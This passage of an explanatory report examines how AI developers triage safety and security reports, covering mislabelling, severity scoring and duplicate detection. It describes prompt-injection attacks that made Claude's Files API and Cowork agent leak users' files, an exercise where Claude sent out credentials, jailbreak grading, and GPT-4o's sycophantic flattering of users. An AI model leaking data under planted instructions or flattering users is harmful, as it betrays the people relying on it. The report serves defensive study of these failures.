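Mislabelled reports also make poor training data. After Wu's team corrected the labels, the recall of three existing methods nearly tripled on average. Pereira and Christiansen found much less effect when they deliberately relabelled half of Microsoft's security reports as ordinary, but they chose those reports at random and trained on hundreds of thousands of others. In Chromium, more than three-quarters of the security reports had the wrong label, and the mislabelled ones were probably those whose wording least suggested an attack. A developer that trains a triage model on its own past decisions may therefore teach it to overlook the same kinds of reports its staff overlooked.

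### The Claude Files API report

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an attacker could obtain a user's private data through a weakness involving Anthropic's Files API, a service for uploading files to Claude. *Claude Pirate*, his blog post on Embrace The Red, records how Anthropic's reporting programme handled the weakness.

Rehberger reported the weakness through HackerOne on 25 October. An hour later the programme closed the report as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. The decision had some logic, since the attack relied on manipulating the model and many security programmes exclude that kind of problem. But the result was the theft of private data, which none of the policies in Piao's study excluded. Rehberger wrote: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He argued that the product's default network settings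 were at fault, so the report described a security vulnerability.

On 30 October, Anthropic told Rehberger that problems of this kind were in scope and that the programme should not have closed the report, and blamed an error in its process. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic contacted Rehberger after the weakness became public. Publication probably helped change the decision, though Rehberger's original objection may have been enough. Publication also alerted potential attackers to an unfixed problem, although Rehberger withheld the exact instructions that made the attack work.

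The report was now in the right category, but the weakness remained. Anthropic's documentation already warned that Claude could leak data and advised users to monitor it and stop it if it did something unexpected. In January 2026, the company released a preview of Cowork, an agent that handles files and other office work for people who don't program. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrated the same weakness in Cowork. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it.

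Anthropic had advised Cowork's users not to give it access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). PromptArmor objected that ordinary office workers can't be expected to recognise an attack on an AI agent. The objection is strong because Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their files. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that by 16 January the company was changing the isolated environment in which Cowork runs code.

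In May, Anthropic published its own account, *How we contain Claude across products*, which includes the Cowork case among the risks the company missed and credits "a third-party disclosure" for bringing it to light. The fault was in software Anthropic had built around the model, and its engineers fixed it there without retraining Claude. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post about the article, identifies the flaw as the one publicised in January. Anthropic's description of the case covers only Cowork and omits the October report and its closure.

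The report was in the wrong category for five days, but 76 more days passed between Anthropic's correction and PromptArmor's demonstration, so misclassification explains only a small part of the delay. None of these accounts explains what happened to the report during those 76 days. Engineers may have been working on a fix that took longer than expected, or Anthropic may have decided that warning users was enough for the time being. Either way, someone still had to assign the report an owner and a priority, and check whether the next product had the same weakness.

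### Can developers separate security from model behaviour?

Rehberger's distinction depends on whether there is an adversary. It works well when the reporter has built the attack, but an engineer who finds one strange upload in a log may not know whether hidden instructions caused it. To choose the right category, the engineer would first have to do much of the investigation that the report is supposed to start.

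Some events also have several causes. Anthropic divides the risks from agents into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks by outsiders. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out confidential credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. An outsider could have planned the same attack, but a legitimate user gave the instructions and the model carried them out. Anthropic responds by relying on limits that work whatever the cause, such as keeping credentials where an agent can't access them. If one limit can address all three risks, the team that builds it should see reports about all of them.

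Developers could instead classify a report by its consequences. Under the usual definition, a problem that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability belongs with the security team. This rule would have sent Rehberger's report to that team immediately, along with the bookkeeping firm's, even though there may have been no attacker in the firm's case. But it works badly for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, because the harm happens outside the system and nobody has stolen or damaged any data.

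Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, issued in August 2026, tries to cover such cases. Transluce is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its policy divides the problems it finds into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
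- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This category includes conventional security faults and a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Most other problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioural flaws, including deception, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

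Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it. For publicly available systems, it usually waits no longer than 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to notify the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep customers from choosing a safer product.

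The third condition is the hardest to apply because a reporter often can't tell whether a fix exists, and the developer has an incentive to say that none does. Google disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about how fixable jailbreaks are. A developer that adopted Transluce's test for its own triage could move a serious problem into the category with weaker obligations by declaring it unfixable.

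The bookkeeping firm's upload would also be a borderline case. It breached confidentiality and may have a simple fix, such as blocking unfamiliar websites, but the upload might not meet the second condition if no attacker could exploit it. Transluce can tolerate this ambiguity because it investigates problems before classifying them, and a behavioural flaw still gets individual consideration. A bug bounty that closes every report outside its scope could end the investigation because of the same ambiguity.

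### Narrow scopes or a single intake?

Developers have good reasons to limit what a security programme accepts. Security engineers know how attackers exploit faults, as Cisco's study showed, but they may not know why a model flatters its users or how to train it not to. Someone who studies model behaviour may overlook a fault in network settings. Specialist teams can develop their own tests and severity scales, and they don't have to read thousands of reports they can't act on.

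A bounty also needs clear rules about payment. If a company pays for any behaviour a reporter finds objectionable, it will receive many reports about ordinary mistakes and have to argue about which ones deserve money. With a published scope, researchers know in advance what work the company will pay for, and triagers can more easily treat similar reports alike.

Narrow scopes require reporters to diagnose a problem before they report it. Herzig's study suggests that reporters are poorly placed to do this even for ordinary software. Rehberger, an experienced security researcher, chose the right channel, yet the programme still closed the report. A customer of the bookkeeping firm would have little chance of choosing correctly between a bounty, a safety mailbox and a thumbs-down button, and might reasonably give up after the first rejection.

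FLARE-AI favours a single intake, where the reporter sends one message and the developer's staff decide who should read it. The staff can give a report two categories, so that the security team examines a leak while the trainers examine the model's behaviour. They can also change the category as they learn more, without asking the reporter to resubmit it.

Collecting all reports in one place doesn't guarantee that the right specialist sees them. Cisco kept reports from its engineers, testers and customers in one database, and security problems still ended up in the ordinary queue because the people labelling them didn't recognise them as security problems. Moving this classification from reporters to the developer's staff helps only if the staff know more than the reporters, or if specialists regularly check a sample of the reports classed as ordinary. Specialist review takes time. At a precision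 of 21%, specialists would read nearly five flagged reports to find one security problem, though this may be worthwhile if the problem would otherwise expose customers' private files.

The two approaches are compatible if the developer decides whether to pay separately from whether to investigate. A bounty can keep a narrow scope while its triagers pass out-of-scope reports, still open, to another team. Then the mistake of 25 October might have left Rehberger without a payment for five days, but his report would have gone straight to someone responsible for Claude's behaviour, who could have noticed that the fault was in the network settings.

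## How do severity ratings go wrong?

Once a report reaches the right team, someone rates its severity, and the rating often determines how long the report waits. Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, surveyed 21 developers who had fixed bugs in open-source projects. Sixteen of them always or usually looked at the severity rating, and two-thirds said it helped them choose which bugs to work on first.

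### Do people agree on how severe a bug is?

Researchers can rarely check whether a severity rating was right, because a tracker doesn't record how much harm a bug would have done if nobody had fixed it. They can more easily check whether people agree. Several people often report the same bug, each choosing a severity, and a triager later links their reports as duplicates. Researchers can then compare ratings of real bugs by reporters who didn't know anyone would compare them. If severity depended only on the bug, the ratings would match.

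Tian's team examined duplicate bug reports from OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse. They left out reports rated "normal", the default, because some reporters never change it. Then they counted how many of the remaining reports belonged to groups of duplicates with conflicting ratings.

| Project | Duplicate reports examined | Share in groups with conflicting ratings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 422 | 28.9% |
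| Mozilla | 1,471 | 36.6% |
| Eclipse | 4,965 | 50.8% |

Two of the researchers read 1,394 reports from 437 of the conflicting groups to check whether triagers had linked reports of different bugs. They found that 95% of the groups described a single problem. Sometimes the same person had reported a bug twice with different severities.

The figure for Eclipse somewhat overstates the disagreement. One dissenting report makes a whole group count as conflicting, and a split between "critical" and "major" counts as much as one between "blocker" and "trivial". But leaving out "normal" hid some disagreements, such as when one reporter chose "major" and another kept the default.

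About 77% of Eclipse's duplicates had the default "normal" rating, and nobody can tell which reporters chose it deliberately. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the severity rating never changed during triage and resolution in more than 90% of reports. Many of those ratings may have been right, but when two duplicates have different ratings, at least one must be wrong.

Security problems show a similar pattern. Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, followed 2,455 reports of Firefox vulnerabilities over ten years. They compared the rating in the bug tracker, which usually comes from the reporter, with later ratings by Mozilla's security team and the US National Vulnerability Database. The three sources ranked the vulnerabilities quite differently. The tracker rating was often missing or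 too low, and the underrated vulnerabilities got lower priority. Of ten vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 77, only two had the same rank in all three sources. Another was in the lowest group in the tracker but the highest in Mozilla's security advisory.

Part of this gap arises because the scales measure different things. The severity rating in Mozilla's tracker measures how badly a bug disrupts people's use of the browser, while the advisory's rating is based on how easily an attacker could exploit the bug and what would happen to users. A bug rated minor in the tracker can therefore be rated a serious vulnerability in the advisory. Triagers may still use the tracker's rating to decide what to fix first.

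### Does a detailed scoring system help?

The security industry's standard severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In version 3.1, an evaluator answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs physical access to the machine and how badly an attack would affect confidentiality. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more as critical.

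For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four vulnerabilities each. The users disagreed most about "Scope", which records whether an attack on one component can affect others outside its security boundary. They split about 60 to 40 on each vulnerability for which the researchers tested this metric. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The users also disagreed about whether exploiting a flaw in Adobe Acrobat with a malicious PDF was a local or a network attack. About 60% chose local because the fault is in software on the victim's computer, while 40% chose network because the file would probably arrive by email.

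Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again. About 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so people had not become stricter or more lenient overall. The changes look like random variation in how the same person applies the scale.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people chose the correct answers. People who used the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One person admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer to get a low score because the honest answers produced a score that seemed too high, so the formula added nothing to that person's first impression.

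The study probably exaggerates everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose questions that experts had found difficult. Evaluators at work also know more about the software, and colleagues often review their scores. But in an earlier survey cited by Wunder and colleagues, which used mostly randomly chosen vulnerabilities and an older version of CVSS, 38% of ratings still differed in severity from those in the national database. Most participants in the newer study found CVSS useful despite its flaws, partly because it gives companies a common way to describe severity.

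### Four causes of bad ratings

A rater may lack information. In a preliminary survey for the CVSS study, one expert couldn't tell which data a vulnerability endangered. The triager who reads the bookkeeping firm's report may not know how many other companies have given the same model access to the web and to private files. Estimates of likelihood can be missing too. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. One of them, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, but it had not yet scored 142 of the 600.

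An ambiguous scale causes disagreement even among people with the same information. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (2022) combined bugs from 17 Java projects and had to devise a common scale because some projects rated severity with numbers and others with words. People may also use the same word for different things. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that CVSS base scores describe a vulnerability's own properties, not how likely attackers are to exploit it. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) concludes that two systems can give different ratings without either being wrong, because they measure different aspects of risk. A developer that asks staff only "how serious is this?" may get one answer about possible harm and another about the number of affected customers.

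Some raters judge a problem by what has happened instead of what could happen. A triager would make this mistake by rating the bookkeeping firm's report on its effect on one small customer. A lack of complaints can also mislead raters, because it is reassuring only if people would have noticed the harm. Even official records of attacks can be late. The US government keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but *Ties at the Top* notes that the date of an entry doesn't show when the attacks began. Attackers may already be exploiting a vulnerability that isn't in the catalog.

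Raters may also have an incentive to choose a low rating, since a high one can delay a launch, commit a team to a deadline or require the company to pay a larger bounty. Adding independent raters partly cancels out random errors, but if all the raters work for the team whose launch is at stake, they may all rate too low. The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the other three because studies of old bug reports can find ratings that look too low but can't show what the rater wanted.

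### When is an investigation worth the cost?

A wrong rating matters most when it changes what the developer does. The rule that an investigation is worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C* helps show when it does. Suppose a report points to a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, and an investigation would cost $2,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so the investigation is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 0.2%.

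Now suppose the triager underrates the loss by one level, on a scale where each level is ten times worse than the one below. The loss appears to be $100,000 and the expected loss $1,000, so the triager closes the report. Going by the study of duplicates, disagreements of at least one level are quite common.

Usually the triager doesn't know the size of the loss either. The rule then needs the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, and this can be far larger than the most likely loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the report is true, and the triager thinks that the loss from a true problem would be one of these:

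| Possible loss | Probability if the report is true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | $9,000 |
| $1 million | 9% | $90,000 |
| $50 million | 1% | $500,000 |

The average loss is $599,000, so the expected loss is $5,990, which justifies the investigation. A triager who used only the most likely loss would calculate an expected loss of $100 and close the report.

The calculation depends heavily on the worst case, which is also the hardest part to estimate. If the company could lose at most $1 million, the expected loss would be only $1,090 and the investigation wouldn't be worth the money. Sensible people could easily disagree about whether a $50 million loss is possible, but they could first spend $200 finding out whether any customer has given the agent access to data that valuable, and then decide whether to spend the rest.

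Disagreement between raters is a sign of uncertainty, and compromising on a middle rating can be a mistake. If one rater expects a $10,000 loss and another a $1 million loss, and they seem equally credible, the average is $505,000. On the tenfold scale, the middle rating represents $100,000. If the loss has a 1% chance of happening, the average justifies a $2,000 investigation but the middle rating doesn't.

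An investigation prevents a loss only if it finds the problem and leads to a fix that works. If engineers find the cause 60% of the time and their fixes prevent half the damage, the benefit in the original example falls from $10,000 to $3,000, which is still enough to justify investigating. If a team has more worthwhile investigations than it has time for, it should start with those that prevent the most harm per dollar.

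Severity ratings also depend on whose losses are counted. If customers would bear 90% of the $1 million loss, a developer that considers only its own share sees an expected loss of $1,000 and decides not to spend the money. The triager can be honest about the facts and still rate the problem too low given everyone else's losses. The same calculation applies to stopping a test that is already running, which one AI lab decided not to do in June 2026.

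### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company weighed a vague warning against favourable test results before updating GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. Most of the automated test results looked good. The new version also seemed popular with the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. But some of the experienced staff who tested the model by talking to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

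The testers worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy, which their hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related issues, but the launch process didn't test for it. The company considered holding back the update because of the testers' concerns, but launched it because users had responded well.

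OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April, and by 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many of them.

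The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update, and it believes this helped make the model more sycophantic. It also used such ratings to judge A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers were among the few sources of evidence without this weakness.

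The testers' concern also had no obvious place in OpenAI's safety process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, which didn't cover a complaint that the model felt wrong. Nobody had the information to say how much harm the problem might do. OpenAI presents the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update. It could probably also have delayed for a few days, asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong and written a short test based on them. With so many users, even a small chance of a harmful change in behaviour would have justified the delay.

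The case is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy before every launch, their concerns would have been weak evidence. The account is also OpenAI's own, and it doesn't suggest that anyone deliberately played down the warning. OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, personality and the like as reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good.

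### Who grades jailbreaks?

When an outsider reports a jailbreak, the company whose model failed usually rates its severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in the AI Frontiers article that developers have a reason to rate jailbreaks low, because they like to advertise models that withstand outside testing. Because the rubrics are often private, a researcher who gets a low rating can't tell whether the company applied its criteria fairly. The criteria also vary between companies, so a jailbreak that gets the top rating at one may attract little interest at another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't compare developers' ratings with independent ratings of the same jailbreaks, which would show how large the bias is.

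Developers have reasons to keep some of a rubric private. Detailed criteria for a jailbreak related to biological weapons might have to specify which answers would help an attacker most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has a similar concern about its own publications. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page warns that publications about AI and cyber threats can create security risks and "information hazards", so experts review them before release. The Forum doesn't apply this argument specifically to grading rubrics. Developers might also worry that researchers would tailor submissions to a published rubric to earn larger payments.

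These concerns justify withholding dangerous examples but are a weaker reason to hide the general criteria. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, publishes some of its criteria. On its *Jailbreak Evaluation* page, for example, 0DIN explains that a jailbreak is more severe if it works on models from several vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish enough detail for a specialist to check a rating, and ideally to let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

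### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework on 30 June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* It developed the framework with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The criteria cover jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, and are meant to help developers and governments describe the risks in the same terms.

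The framework has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to find its initial level.

| Criterion | What it measures | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
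| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The score rises as the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work scores 0 |

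If the capability gain is zero, the evaluator stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had gotten a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner can already detect the flaw.

The framework addresses several common causes of bad ratings. Ratings depend on what attackers could do with a jailbreak, so evaluators can give a high rating before anyone is harmed. Evaluators can raise the initial level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. This makes it harder for a company to argue for a lower rating after seeing the result, although an evaluator who wants a low rating can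 still give low scores on the individual criteria. Capability gain is the easiest criterion to score low, because a developer can argue that attackers could get the same help from other models.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by the same amount, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying probabilities and losses: log(*p* × *H*) = log *p* + log *H*. But this works only if a point for discoverability changes the risk about as much as a point for capability gain, and Anthropic offers no evidence that it does. Wunder and colleagues note that critics of CVSS have made a similar complaint about its formula.

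A technique can also score 0 on discoverability because a trusted researcher has kept it confidential, so a researcher who behaves responsibly may get a lower rating than one who posts the jailbreak online. The low score makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but someone else may find the same technique next week, and a developer that used the rating to postpone a fix would then have to hurry. Evaluators could use their discretion to raise the level in advance, though the draft doesn't require them to.

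Anthropic calls the framework an early draft, and its announcement includes no test of whether different people give the same jailbreak the same level. Experience with CVSS suggests they often won't, particularly on questions such as whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert. A test would take fairly little effort. Anthropic and its partners could ask staff at each company to rate the same twenty jailbreaks separately, then compare the results and rewrite the criteria that caused the most disagreement.

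The industry has since moved closer to a common scale. Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026) that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November. It considers the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria suit an attack that someone has designed and can repeat. They would be little help in rating the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, or the bookkeeping assistant's upload if no attacker was involved.

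## When are two reports really about the same problem?

A triager who rates a strange upload as minor may reconsider after learning that thirty other customers have reported one. Those reports are hard to find because people describe the same event in different words. A triager who groups reports wrongly may close a real problem along with an unrelated one.

### How duplicate detection works

Software for finding duplicates usually starts by turning each report into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the traditional method, each number stands for one word, and rarer words count for more. Rakha, Bezemer and Hassan (2017), in *Revisiting the Performance Evaluation of Automated Approaches*, give the basic formula:

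weight of a word = (times it occurs in the report) × (number of reports / number of reports containing it)

Suppose a tracker holds 10,000 reports, of which 4,000 contain "file" and 100 contain "PDF". Each occurrence of "file" gets a weight of 2.5 (10,000/4,000) and each occurrence of "PDF" gets 100 (10,000/100), so two reports that both mention PDFs are much more likely to match than two that both mention files. Many systems use the logarithm of this ratio, which narrows the gap.

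Newer systems use embeddings, vectors that a neural network produces to represent the meaning of the whole text. "Sent my accounts to a stranger" and "unexpected upload to an external host" share no important words, but their embeddings may still be close.

The software then compares the new report's vector *a* with the vector *b* of each earlier report, often using the cosine of the angle between them:

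similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

With word weights, this score is 0 if the reports have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The software ranks the earlier reports by their scores. Some methods also use other fields in the tracker. One of these, REP, combines the similarity of the titles and descriptions with five other features, such as whether both reports name the same component. It uses duplicates that triagers have already found to learn how much weight to give each feature.

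Finally, a person or a language model reads the top candidates and decides whether any matches. This step matters because the first candidate can be wrong. In an OpenOffice example from Rakha and colleagues, REP's first suggestion for a new report called "Copying and pasting appends line break" was "Cannot copy from Writer to any other software unless pasted". The true match, "Linefeed added by copy & paste", came second.

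Researchers usually measure these tools by their recall at *k*, the share of duplicates whose true match is among the first *k* suggestions:

recall at *k* = (duplicates with a true match in the first *k* suggestions) / (all duplicates tested)

*Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four duplicate reports. The true match is the second suggestion for one report, the fourth for another and the eighth for a third, and it is missing from the top ten for the last. Recall at 1 is therefore 0, recall at 5 is 50% and recall at 10 is 75%.

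Researchers calculate recall only for reports that have a duplicate, so it doesn't measure how often a tool would lead someone to merge two different problems, which is more dangerous than missing a duplicate. A triager who always accepted the tool's first suggestion would file every new problem under an old ticket, and the tool's recall would stay the same.

### How accurate are the tools?

Runeson, Alexandersson and Nyholm (2007) ran an early test at the phone maker Sony Ericsson, described in *Detection of duplicate defect reports using natural language processing*. They built a prototype and estimated that such techniques could potentially find about two-thirds of duplicates. According to Borg, Runeson and colleagues (2014), in *A Replicated Study on Duplicate Detection*, the prototype found about 40%, and the researchers expected it to save about 20 hours of triage per 1,000 reports.

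Borg's team then tried an ordinary search engine on 20,175 reports about Android, and only 13.8% of the true matches appeared in the top ten results. Much of the drop comes from a stricter test. Earlier studies tested whether a tool could find one original report, but this one tested whether it could find every duplicate, and 160 of the Android reports had at least 20 duplicates, more than a list of ten can show.

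Rakha and colleagues found a more general problem with the published figures. Researchers had often tested tools only on reports from a short period, such as a single year. This excluded duplicates whose originals were older and left the tools with fewer wrong candidates to choose from. When Rakha's team let two tools search all the earlier reports, as a real triager would, recall at 5 fell in every project.

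| Project | Tool | Recall at 5, chosen period only | Recall at 5, all earlier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | BM25F (compares words only) | 52% | 28% |
| Mozilla | REP | 58% | 43% |
| Eclipse | BM25F | 60% | 49% |
| Eclipse | REP | 67% | 55% |
| OpenOffice | BM25F | 53% | 41% |
| OpenOffice | REP | 58% | 45% |

Results also depend on the age of the test data. Zhang and colleagues compared three tools on reports from 2012–2014 and 2018–2020, and the results differed significantly between the two periods in all but one comparison. Results also varied with the issue tracker a project used, partly because GitHub has fewer standard fields than Bugzilla. On recent reports from six projects, the best tools put the true match in the top five 40% to 60% of the time. REP, then about ten years old, beat newer neural networks on most of the projects.

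Rakha's team got better scores by searching fewer reports. They filtered out some candidates according to how and when developers had resolved them, because a bug fixed long ago is unlikely to be the cause of a new report. That assumption is riskier for AI models, since a new version can bring back an old behaviour. A developer that used this filter would be less likely to merge a new report into an entry marked "fixed", but might not notice that an old problem had returned.

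### What language models add

*CUPID* (2023) used ChatGPT to pick out the essential information in each report and then ranked the candidates with REP. Its recall at 10 was between 60.2% and 65.4% on three datasets, 5% to 8% better than the best earlier method.

More recent systems also let a language model make the final decision. Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026), in *TianoForge*, describe one for a firmware project. It ranks earlier reports once by their embeddings and once by the words they share, and then combines the two lists with this formula:

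score = 1 / (60 + rank in one list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the other)

A report ranked third on both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other (0.0307). The language model reads the five best candidates, with instructions to call two reports duplicates only if they have the same root cause in the same component, and to treat unclear cases as different.

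That is a sensible default for safety reports, because a missed duplicate mostly wastes time while a wrong merge can hide a danger. But the researchers tested it on only 75 bugs, too few to show how reliably it finds duplicates. In the six projects that Zhang and colleagues studied, about 3% to 10% of reports were duplicates, and at that rate 75 bugs would include two to eight duplicates.

*PROBE* (2026) offers stronger evidence. It compares bugs that coding agents find with bugs that a project's maintainers fixed, and uses a language model to judge whether two descriptions match. On 17,177 pairs, the model had 98.5% precision and recall. It also rejected all 16,708 pairs that a simple similarity filter would have removed, so a developer could use the filter to skip about 97% of the comparisons without losing a match.

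These descriptions came with code, which most complaints about a chatbot don't, and someone sorting one-line complaints has much less to work with. Even with technical evidence, people can miscount the underlying bugs. *GPTrace* (2025), which groups crashes by their embeddings, used a collection of more than 340,000 inputs that make programs crash. The collection originally had 61 labels for the bugs responsible, but some labels turned out to be duplicates, and merging them left 54.

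### Merging can help engineers find the cause

Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues (2008) argue in *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* that the main waste comes from closing duplicates and discarding the information in them. In their survey, most developers had come across duplicates but few considered them a serious problem. Developers do often treat duplicates as clutter, and processing them takes time. *The bug report duplication problem* found that analysing a report and checking that it was valid sometimes took more than 20 minutes.

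The table covers 16,511 main reports from Eclipse and the 27,838 duplicates that developers had linked to them. It shows the average number of different items in a main report before and after adding the information from its duplicates.

| Information | Main report alone | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Software versions | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Screenshots | 0.14 | 0.28 |
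| Stack traces that differ in their first five lines | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Bettenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which developer would fix each bug. When they included duplicates in the training data, the right developer was among its first five guesses 56.0% of the time, compared with 50.8% without them. The largest gain in a single run was nearly nine percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training data, as the duplicates nearly tripled the number of reports. The study covered only Eclipse and didn't test whether developers fixed bugs faster with the merged information. The researchers acknowledge that the additional details could distract developers.

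Still, merging could help with the bookkeeping assistant. The developer can learn little from one report of an upload, but twelve together might show that every upload involved a spreadsheet of more than 20 megabytes. That would suggest that the agent looks for an outside website when its own converter runs out of memory. Engineers can see such a pattern only if the tracker keeps the details of all twelve reports.

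### Similar symptoms, different faults

A crash often leaves a stack trace, but a bad answer from a model doesn't show what went wrong. The fault could be in the model's training, its instructions, the tools it uses or the servers that run it, and a user might describe any of them as "Claude has got worse".

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but the company found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August because the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers eventually found three separate bugs in the infrastructure.

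The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults behind the drop. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. The odd characters were a useful clue, but a user who only got a poor answer couldn't tell which fault was responsible.

The problems also overlapped in time. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a 9 September update that describes two of them. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and became more common from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Someone who complained about Sonnet 4 on 30 August could have run into either. An earlier fault had also affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

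The update described both problems as resolved. But on 12 September, Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that the second problem had also affected Opus 3. It declared the whole incident over on 17 September.

Better text matching would probably have made the three bugs behind Claude's performance issues harder to tell apart, because it would have grouped complaints that sounded alike. The model, the time of the request and the server that handled it were more useful for separating them. Claude runs on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), and users don't know which server handled their request, so a developer has to attach this information to a complaint.

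Researchers who study compilers, the programs that turn source code into software, also need to identify duplicate reports. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) explains that a compiler bug report often contains little more than a test program and some settings, so comparing text doesn't work. With bisection, engineers instead run the test on older and newer versions of the compiler until they find the change that first made it fail. If two reports lead to the same change, they are probably duplicates. An AI developer could similarly replay the requests behind complaints on its old configurations, if it has saved both. It would need to run each request many times, since a model's answers vary.

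The opposite mistake is to treat one fault as several because its symptoms differ. A bug that cuts off the end of a long document could make one customer's agent miss an instruction not to upload files, and make another's invent figures to replace those in the lost text. A triager would probably send these reports to different teams, and neither team would realise how much damage the bug was doing.

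### One ticket with two causes

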